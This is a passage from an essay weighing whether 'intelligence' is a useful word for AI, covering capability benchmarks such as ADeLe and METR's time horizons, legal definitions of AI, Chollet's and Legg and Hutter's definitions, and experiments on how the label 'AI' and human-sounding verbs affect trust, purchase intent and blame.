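This is probably the best evidence that a vocabulary of capabilities can separate likely successes from likely failures, which an average score can't do because it gives the same forecast for every question. But 0.75 is still far from certainty, and on new benchmarks the forecasts got worse mainly for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, succeeded fairly often even at level 5, so the researchers had too few hard questions to find the models' limits. The ADeLe Team, named after the researchers' set of questions, acknowledge in a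 later essay, *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

### Task length and danger thresholds

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, became better known for measuring them on a single scale, the time people need for a task. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the procedure. METR gives each task to several people and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of nearly two hours. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post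 by a METR staff member.

A time horizon given in hours is easy to understand but can be misread. A model with a five-hour horizon fails at half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, and it may finish the others in minutes. The figure doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or could do an employee's job for that long. The ADeLe Team point out that the time horizon closely resembles their own volume scale, and argue that any single dimension has limited power to explain or predict.

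METR has also had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", a phrase from the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. One of the new tasks was to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

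Upper limits matter because developers have tied safety commitments to them. In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability in advance and commits to having certain safeguards in place once a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, for instance, has a threshold for models that could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give them. Applying this threshold does not require deciding whether a model is intelligent, but it does require deciding what counts as "meaningful" help. The company also has to show that a model lacks the capability, which is harder than showing that a model has it, because a model that fails at a problem might have succeeded with better instructions or more time.

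Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, can be described by its results on specific tasks. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily verified results, largely because of its performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried Fable 5.2 on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. It did not meet the group's standard for its employees, even though it was one of the top two models on Epoch's index of overall capability.

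A manager could use this description to decide what work to give the model, and "the most intelligent model so far" would be a poor substitute. The description still comes to some extent from interested parties, since METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

### Laws that name a function

Lawmakers have a similar choice when they decide what a law applies to. In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that they should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to do this. A legal definition should cover the cases the law is meant for and few others, and people should be able to tell whether it covers them. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important requirements. He proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and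 name its source. The source might be a technical approach, such as training a program by rewarding it for success, an application, such as face recognition, or a capability, such as physically interacting with the surroundings.

Nicholas Garcia's essay *When Not to Define AI*, which closes a handbook of legal definitions from Aspen Digital, reaches a similar view from the experience of drafting laws. Definitions of AI tend to be either so narrow that companies can easily evade them or so broad that they cover ordinary software. Drafters cope by adding other terms, such as "high-risk system" and "consequential decision", and Garcia observes that these terms often determine who has to do what. He suggests that in some cases they might be enough alone. Discrimination and unsafe products are older than AI, and a law can prohibit them whatever technology is involved.

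The handbook gives some evidence that this approach lasts longer. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, there was a push to modify definitions based on what AI systems can do, and the OECD updated its own. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019, needed no update because it used the term "automated decision systems". The definitions that needed repair were the ones that listed capabilities. This somewhat weakens the case for using capabilities everywhere, since legislatures can't revise a list every few months as testers can.

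California's privacy regulator followed the bill's approach in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which it finalised in 2025. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business that uses such technology for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or an apartment, must tell them beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out.

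Suppose an employer rejects every applicant who scores below 70 on a ranking program. Whether these rules apply depends on whether a human was involved, not on whether the program is a neural network or a spreadsheet formula. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the score, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Having a manager glance at the list doesn't exempt the employer, although an applicant may find it hard to prove that the manager only glanced. People can still dispute whether the rules apply, but the dispute is now about whether anyone properly considered the application, which is what the applicant cares about.

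Naming a function works only if lawmakers know what the function is. According to the handbook, developers of general-purpose models find it harder to foresee how other people will use them. The European Union's AI Act has a separate category for these models, with thresholds for the amount of computation used to train them. Garcia accepts that some laws need a definition of AI.

A specific term can also be too narrow. In April 2025, members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, were debating a resolution on how its free-software guidelines apply to AI models. One of the main questions was whether a model counts as free software if its makers withhold the training data. A participant wanted to write "LLM", for "large language model", because "AI" was much broader. Russ Allbery replied that the resolution would apply to many things that weren't LLMs, and suggested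 "machine learning model" (quoted in PEB, 2025).

If Debian had adopted "LLM", the rule could have excluded programs that recognise speech or sort photographs, though their makers can withhold training data just as easily. The term is precise, but too narrow for the rule's purpose. Allbery's alternative, "machine learning", suits that purpose better, but it is one of the three terms that the Georgetown center stopped using because they were misleading. The two choices are compatible, because Debian needed a term that covered every case of a particular problem, while the center wanted readers to understand one case at a time.

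### Is "reasoning" any clearer than "intelligence"?

Replacing "intelligence" with "reasoning", "planning" and "understanding" might just exchange one unclear word for three. Freire and colleagues list both "reasoning" and "intelligence" as misleading terms. They cite Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that researchers should call the steps a model writes before its answer "intermediate computations" instead of "reasoning", because the steps are generated text and may not show how the model reached the answer. Freire and colleagues also cite studies in which models reasoned less robustly than people and were worse at applying their abilities to new problems. This may be true of the models studied, but it would be hard to maintain about the newest systems, given the theorems they have proved. The argument about the written steps still holds, because a correct proof doesn't show how the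 system found it.

A second problem is that a test may not measure the capability it is named for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the debate over whether benchmarks for "language understanding" measure it. They also criticize a paper that described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".

Evaluators have themselves found much support for this complaint. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with what the questions demanded. For each benchmark, they calculated the overlap as a share of all the abilities that the designers claimed or the questions measured. The highest overlap was 40%, for a set of science problems, and nine benchmarks scored zero, including one called "Reasoning". Zhou and colleagues explain that some benchmarks have too narrow a range of difficulty in the ability they are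 named after, while others also require abilities that their designers never mentioned. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logic also requires considerable competence in most of the other abilities. These results depend on the team's own rubrics, so a critic who doubts that the rubrics capture reasoning need not accept them.

The ADeLe Team responds to the first problem by proposing that people measure how far AI can reason instead of arguing about whether it can. They conclude that "AI can reason, but only up to a point", and that their scales can locate that point for each model. This answers the charge of vagueness well, because a rubric with sample questions defines "logical reasoning, level 4" clearly enough for different raters to give similar answers. The psychologists of 1921 did not define "intelligence" that clearly. The forecasts also show that the ratings aren't arbitrary.

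Accurate forecasts don't show that the scales have the right names. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predict results about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team say that the initial choice of dimensions doesn't matter much, provided that researchers then build predictive models from them. If so, accurate forecasts support the method as a whole but don't show whether the "logical reasoning" scale measures what people ordinarily mean by reasoning. If the researchers gave that scale a neutral code, as McDermott advised programmers to do, the forecasts would be just as accurate. People would have to read the rubric to know what the code meant, but those who rely on the score should probably read it anyway.

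Even a perfectly labelled capability profile covers only what a system can do when it is tested. It leaves out how efficiently the system could learn to do something new, which the AI researcher François Chollet regards as the core of intelligence.

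## The case for keeping the word

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a task they know about in advance, either by writing the solution into the program or by supplying enough training data. His extreme case is a program with a table that stores a good move for each of a huge number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one and uses its move. With enough entries, it can master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it is useless at another game until someone fills a new table. A rich developer could build up a long list of capabilities this way.

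Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. A system gets more credit for learning tasks with high "generalization difficulty", where the simplest of the programs that do best in training would need a lot of editing to do well when tested.

Suppose programs A and B each read a firm's invoices, expense claims and delivery notes, and each gets 95% of them right. The firm then starts receiving customs declarations, which neither developer planned for. The programs start with equally little information about customs, and staff correct their mistakes.

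| Customs declarations seen so far | A reads correctly | B reads correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 95% |

In these invented figures, A's capability profile matches B's at both the start and the end. But B needed a hundredth of the practice, so by Chollet's definition it is more intelligent, and a firm whose paperwork keeps changing should buy B. The comparison is fair only because both programs started with the same knowledge. If B's developers had already trained it on customs forms, some of its apparent quickness would have come from that training.

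This also lets Chollet answer the complaint that people move the standard whenever a machine meets it, as they did with chess. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and so can probably learn other things. The same doesn't follow for a chess program whose engineers worked out the solution and wrote it down. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

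In 2019 he thought that neural networks were much like his lookup table. That comparison is not plausible for systems that have proved previously unproved theorems. But his distinction still matters, because a system can handle new problems well and still have needed far more training than a person.

An eliminativist can accept Chollet's argument and still write "learning efficiency" instead of "intelligence". Chollet already offers a longer term, "skill-acquisition efficiency", and does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. Testers could also report how many examples a system needs to reach a given score. His argument gives them good reason to measure more than capabilities, but less reason to call the extra measurement "intelligence".

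### Success in many environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter have a different reason for thinking that a list is not enough. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reduce ten definitions by psychologists to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory, which matter because they help an agent succeed. A machine might achieve the same effect through capacities that people lack, and a list based on human abilities, like the OECD's, could miss those.

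They then turn this into a formula. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The agent's score in each environment is the total reward it can expect, which is never more than 1. Its universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of these scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's score in it. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within the limit.

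The weights favour agents that expect simple patterns. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

The weights also lower the scores of specialists. Suppose the only environments were two simple games, with descriptions of 3 and 4 bits, and chess, with a description of 12 bits (real descriptions would be far longer). A program that plays perfect chess and scores nothing elsewhere gets 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. A crude learner that mostly repeats actions that were rewarded before might score 0.5 in both simple games and nothing at chess. Its total is 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.09, nearly 400 times as much. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learner for this reason.

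Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ, exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. Legg and Hutter can't say where a person would rank on it, which is odd for a measure of intelligence, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might do better than people.

The eliminativist's answer is stronger here than it was for Chollet. Legg and Hutter say that their measure is meaningful whether or not anyone considers it a measure of intelligence, so they could call it "breadth of success". The two definitions also conflict. An impossibly large table of correct responses would score very high on Υ, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent succeeds. To Chollet, such a table shows only that somebody else did the learning. If both sides give up the word "intelligence", as in Chalmers's method, they can agree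 that the table succeeds widely and learns nothing. They can still disagree, without using the word, about which property AI researchers should aim for.

A defender of the word might reply that nobody would have thought of comparing the two measures without the everyday idea of intelligence, which both try to make exact. That is probably true, and it supports using the word to introduce the subject, but it gives little reason to use it in the results.

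### General and universal

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, told a podcast that there is "no such thing". He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, saying people are terrible at it compared with machines because they can't remember enough lines of play. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

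A universal intelligence would be good at every possible problem. No known system is, and the "no free lunch" theorem is often taken to rule one out. According to the theorem, all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. Legg and Hutter call their measure universal, but it avoids the theorem by giving simple environments more weight.

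Chollet had already taken a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well probably tend to swim well too, so it makes sense to call somebody generally fit, even though nobody is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and depends on the range of tasks. This supports LeCun's claim that people are specialised, but it also supports Hassabis's claim that "general" need not mean "universal".

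Hassabis further argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, Alan Turing's idealised computers, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This argument is weak, because with unlimited memory and data even Chollet's lookup table could master any video game. Hassabis also argued that people invented chess and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is much better evidence, because they did so with limited memory and time.

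Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis seems to be about words. LeCun would hardly deny that people invented aeroplanes, and Hassabis does not claim that people play chess as well as computers. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. The theorems that AI systems have proved since then are a reason to revisit that forecast, which is easier if it names the tasks the systems were supposed to fail at.

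LeCun wants to drop "general" but keep "intelligence". The Decoder reported that he and his co-authors would replace "artificial general intelligence" with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to The Decoder, he has also said that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. A supporter of replacing the word would ask him to say only that the models can't solve new problems without prior training, because people could test that claim on particular problems without first agreeing on what "real intelligence" is.

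### A word for comparing people, animals and machines

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo (2022) argues for keeping the word "intelligence" because he thinks several sciences need a shared term. He admits to feeling "the lure" of eliminativism, the view that the word should be dropped, since researchers still struggle to say what intelligence is after a century of work. Jensen wanted to keep the word for comparing species, and Coelho Mollo would extend the comparison to machines.

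A useful concept of intelligence, he argues, should not favour one species, living things over artificial ones, or one kind of internal mechanism. It should stay fairly close to how scientists already use the word, and it should do some work that no other term does. He proposes to call a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
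- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in the light of past experience.

He treats these as symptoms of intelligence rather than a strict definition. What counts as "often enough" depends on whether it is useful to call a particular system intelligent.

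He argues that "intelligent" describes a different group of things from "cognitive" or "rational". Cognition includes fixed routines and perceptual biases, so even bacteria might have it, and he thinks calling them slightly intelligent would add little to calling them cognitive. Deep Blue made rational moves, but only at chess, so it was not intelligent.

Researchers do useful work with broad words they can't define. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls cognition "notoriously difficult to define", but notes that scientists study it in bees, octopuses and slime moulds, and proposes that people who study AI learn from that work. According to its *Research Program*, SCIoI, a Berlin research cluster to which Coelho Mollo has belonged, is looking for principles behind all forms of intelligence, whether in a robot, a computer program, a human or an animal.

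A broad word can also remind researchers of a large goal. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, writes that many AI researchers had turned since the 1980s to what he calls "technical AI", solving particular problems very successfully but no longer trying to build a complete intelligent agent. He suggests that this might be "too modest a move". Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, discusses the opposing idea that the industry should turn from AGI to more achievable tasks.

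Eliminativists can reasonably reply to Coelho Mollo that his four symptoms could replace the word "intelligence". A zoologist can write that an octopus opened an unfamiliar jar faster on each attempt, which is more informative to other researchers than "the octopus behaved intelligently". A chess program can be goal-directed without being general, and a chatbot can be general but learn nothing lasting from its conversations. One word for all four symptoms is useful only if they tend to occur together, which needs to be shown with evidence.

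The word is easier to defend as the name of a field. People who study robots and people who study octopuses can attend the same conference without believing that the two work alike, and restriction would let them keep "intelligence" in the field's name while leaving it out of their papers. But by Machery's argument, the Berlin cluster may be looking for common principles that do not exist. If it finds such principles, they will be a strong argument for keeping the word.

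### Is it neutral to refuse mental words?

Herman Cappelen wants to abandon the word "democracy", but he defends using ordinary mental terms for machines. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT understands questions, knows things and has goals, and that people who refuse to say this often assume what they need to prove.

Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that a language model is "just" autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is valuable even though it consists of linen and cotton. A critic could add that predicting text explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded that the model understands them, and if it excludes that, the critic has assumed without argument that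 the model doesn't understand. This doesn't address a critic who means that prediction explains all the text and leaves nothing for understanding to explain. But brain cells presumably explain everything a person says in the same way, and people still understand things. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) also argues that calling language models "just next-token predictors" needs further justification.

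Cappelen and Dever begin with what people can observe. People can see that a robot walks without having a theory of walking, and they learn from this that walking doesn't require muscles. Similarly, Cappelen and Dever say, anyone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France can see that it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, whatever knows things has beliefs, and whatever answers questions is acting with a goal. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent "on par with humans".

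Defenders of the word deny that people are only speaking figuratively when they describe software as doing something intelligent. A man who says his refrigerator is angry with him will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators get angry. But if he says ChatGPT found the error in his code and the friend asks whether it really did, he will say yes and point to the line. People also have no more exact phrase for what ChatGPT did, whereas someone who says "noon" and means 11:55 can give the exact time.

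Cappelen and Dever's argument, which uses the verbs "understands", "knows", "believes" and "plans", is a serious objection to Tucker's rule against such verbs, but a less serious one to McDermott's temporary ban on names like UNDERSTAND. It has little bearing on eliminativism about "intelligence", since somebody could accept all of it and still think that "intelligence" is too vague to be useful.

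The main difficulty with Cappelen and Dever's argument is that its starting point isn't neutral either. Walking is a movement that anyone can see, but the critic disputes whether understanding is visible in the same way. Cappelen and Dever answer that no starting point will satisfy every sceptic, and that theirs is how most people without a theory react. A writer who wants to stay out of the argument can report that the program's text named the right city.

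People's reactions are also weaker evidence than Cappelen and Dever suggest. They invented their conversations about refrigerators and code, and a speaker who refuses to take a statement back may be sincere and mistaken. They also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues of more than 600,000 research papers, which found that anthropomorphic language was common and increasing. They take this as a sign that people are detecting real mental states, but campaigners against such language could cite the same figures to show the extent of the problem. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy has human-centred assumptions built into it, but holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions too.

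## Does calling a system "AI" mislead people?

Tucker objects to the term "artificial intelligence" partly because of a prediction that readers will think a machine is cleverer than it is if a writer calls it AI. Researchers can test this by giving different groups of people the same text, changing only the words that describe the machine. Some experiments have varied the label "AI" and others have varied human verbs such as "decides", and a result for one may not apply to the other.

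It also matters what studies measure. A patient who reads about a diagnostic program described as "AI" might believe it is more accurate, trust it more, blame its maker less for a mistake, or follow its advice more often. One of these effects can occur without the others, just as many people believe that flying is safe but still refuse to fly.

### Beliefs about what a system is like

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared ten terms that researchers have used for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In the first study, 397 adults, most of them British, each saw one term with no other information and rated whatever they took it to mean on scales from 1 to 5. The average ratings were as follows.

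| Term | Complexity | Control by people | Human likeness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Automated system | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Computer | 3.25 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Decision support system | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
| Machine learning | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
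| Robot | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Technical system | 3.60 | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.88 |

The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variance in ratings of competence, 14% each for control and human likeness, and 11% for complexity. It accounted for more of the variance in how familiar the system seemed (44%) and how clearly people could picture it (36%).

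These results give the campaigners some support. "Artificial intelligence" scored highest of the ten terms for human likeness, which covered having a mind, intentions and emotions. It also scored higher than "automated system", which is close to Bender and Hanna's preferred substitute, by 0.30 points for competence and 0.57 for complexity. Those gaps are about 0.5 and 0.8 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers varied around the average. But its human-likeness score of 2.39 was below the midpoint, so people who read "artificial intelligence" mostly disagreed that the system had a mind. They also rated it no more competent than a "computer program".

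The ten terms also don't all refer to the same thing. A computer is a physical object, and the name "decision support system" implies that someone else makes the decision. People who rate the terms differently may therefore be right to do so.

Langer and colleagues also asked whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The wording made no significant difference. No term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while the average ratings of the easiest and hardest tasks were 1.8 points apart. The researchers suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human". They may be right, but this question comes closer than any of their others to testing Tucker's prediction.

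In a more recent experiment, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant with either one function or three. Those who saw three functions thought it could do more things, but the number of functions had no other reliable effect on the study's six measures, which included trust. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to describe systems by their capabilities, since participants seemed to notice the extra functions without concluding much else from them.

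### Trust and the wish to buy

For their second study, Langer and colleagues used two stories from a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system evaluates a call-centre worker named Chris from recordings of his calls. In the other, a system tells Chris which machine part to check in a factory, based on how often parts have broken down. Each of the 622 participants read one story, with the system described by one of six terms or replaced by "a manager". They rated their trust in the decision and its fairness to Chris from 1 to 7.

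| Who or what decides | Trust: evaluating calls | Fairness: evaluating calls | Trust: assigning checks | Fairness: assigning checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.80 | 5.38 | 5.96 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 3.00 | 4.94 | 5.62 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 3.74 | 4.73 | 5.73 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 3.41 | 4.86 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 3.15 | 5.28 | 5.91 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 3.38 | 5.14 | 5.67 |
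| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.05 | 4.60 | 5.56 |

In the call-centre story, "artificial intelligence" came last for both trust and fairness. People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more, a gap of about one standard deviation, and thought it fairer by about two-thirds of one. "Automated system" and "computer program" did not differ significantly from "artificial intelligence", so a journalist who switched to "automation" might not have changed readers' trust. In the factory story, though, the statistical model came last.

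The term had no effect on a longer set of questions about procedural justice, such as whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. The system's task affected trust far more than the term did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher when it assigned checks than when it evaluated calls.

Langer and colleagues warn that the choice of term could determine whether a study replicates an earlier finding. Lee had found no significant difference between trust in a manager and trust in an algorithm for factory assignments. The new study replicated that result when the system was called a "computer program" or "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the manager significantly more. The warning is fair, but the differences between terms are smaller than this contrast suggests. After an adjustment for interest in technology, trust was 0.44 points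 lower for "artificial intelligence" than for the manager and 0.24 points lower for "robot", and only the first gap was statistically significant.

Marketing researchers have found similar distrust of the label. In Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, Mesut Cicek describes experiments in which more than 1,000 American adults read the same product description either with or without a mention of AI. Those who saw the term were less willing to buy, which Cicek attributes to lower emotional trust. The effect was stronger for risky products.

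In *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, also from the university, Cicek's co-author Dogan Gursoy and his colleagues recommend that luxury hotels and restaurants write "high-tech" or "advanced technology" instead of "AI". A hotel that did this would comply with the Georgetown center's ban on "AI" but tell its guests even less about the software.

*The influence of perceived design source (AI vs. human)* notes that in some studies people like a product more when they think AI designed it, and in others they like it less. In *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, Cheng and Nam (2026) told some shoppers that the person modelling a product in a photo was AI-generated. This made the picture seem eerie and the product riskier. It also made people less inclined to express themselves through the product, except when the product was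 functional.

A fuller description can also be a sales technique. In *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026) predicted that people would be keener to buy if they learned what human data an AI had been trained on. Their example is a ready meal developed by a system trained on the tastes of millions of people. The first of their four experiments supported the prediction. Tucker would presumably welcome the extra detail, but perhaps not its use to increase sales.

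### Human verbs

Emily Bender helped run one of the first experiments on whether human-sounding descriptions make people trust software, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invented 16 products and paired them by type, such as a language tutor with another tutoring app. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one with human-sounding language and one without. The 954 participants saw one pitch of each kind in every pair and chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one they thought would give its users better results, or both.

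People chose the human-sounding pitch 51.0% of the time for themselves and 50.9% of the time for users in general, and neither figure differs significantly from 50%. Each figure is based on nearly 5,000 choices, so an average effect of more than two or three percentage points would probably have shown up.

In the first round of the experiment, people seemed to prefer products said to "know" or "believe" things. This pattern disappeared in the second round, when the researchers swapped the kinds of language between products and people still preferred the same ones, which were recommendation systems and personal assistants. Age was the only personal characteristic significantly linked to the choices. People aged 61 to 65 preferred the human-sounding pitches, but the overall result for age only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers tested five such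 characteristics in several ways.

Forcing people to choose also makes their answers harder to interpret. Many participants said they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less harm. One trusted AI more to move goods than to move people. Someone choosing this way might find a human-sounding pitch more convincing and still pick the other product.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided this problem by measuring people's opinions before and after they read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version in which nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read one in which nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers surveyed 815 Americans between January and May 2026, when chatbots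 were already familiar.

The study used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They can provide evidence that wording has no effect, whereas a failure to find an effect does not by itself show that there is none. For the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control to AI, the effectiveness of safety testing and AI's effect on society. It was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence against an effect was weaker for language models alone, where seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive and the one about teachers weakly favoured an effect.

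A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and their view of AI's effect on society did change. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if it had changed than if it hadn't. So a single reading session can change people's minds, and the text's claims seem to have mattered much more than its verbs. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure might still have an effect that one session can't reveal.

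Neither experiment tests the label "AI". Inie and colleagues' products had names such as DermAI Scan whichever pitch people read, and both versions Hou and colleagues quote mention "today's AI boom". Langer and colleagues did test the label, but that was before ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated their ten-term comparison since. Their ratings may well be out of date. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people choose for AI, found that the public had rapidly come to see it as warmer and more human-like.

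### Blame

Tucker's fourth rule forbids writers to attribute actions to technology, on the assumption that such sentences let people escape responsibility. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) supports this assumption only in part. Participants read about a picture-making system described either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist in its own right. Those who read the second description held the AI more responsible and the human artist less, but they also held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. When they divided up a payment or a fine, they assigned a smaller share to the artist and a larger one to the technologist.

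If this carries over to other software, a sentence like "the AI rejected her claim" would shift blame from the office that used the program to the company that built it. However, the two descriptions differed by more than a few verbs.

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested how grammar affects blame. They had 122 students read about Dr. A.I., a chatbot whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. On a scale from 1 to 100, average blame for the AI was 50 in the first version and 49 in the second.

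Because the ratings were unevenly spread, Petersen and Almor relied on a model that uses only their order. Its results indicated that the first version increased blame for the AI among students with little experience of AI, and reduced blame for the company. Yet the company's average rating was slightly higher in that version, at 72 against 69. The study had 122 students and its results were close to the threshold for significance, so the finding needs to be repeated before editors change style guides because of it.

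Two larger experiments found no effect of wording on blame. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about driving systems. Blame averaged 3.50 out of 5 in one group and 3.52 in the other. The "trustworthy" group agreed more strongly that such systems care about people's well-being, but its guidelines said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may have remembered what they read. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. For both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on the ranking of any of the three.

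### What people do

None of these experiments measured whether people rely more on a system because of what it is called, and Langer and colleagues say that their studies did not measure behaviour. Opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a label saying that a post was AI-generated affected what people believed, but not how willing they said they were to share it. Labels that didn't mention AI reduced sharing.

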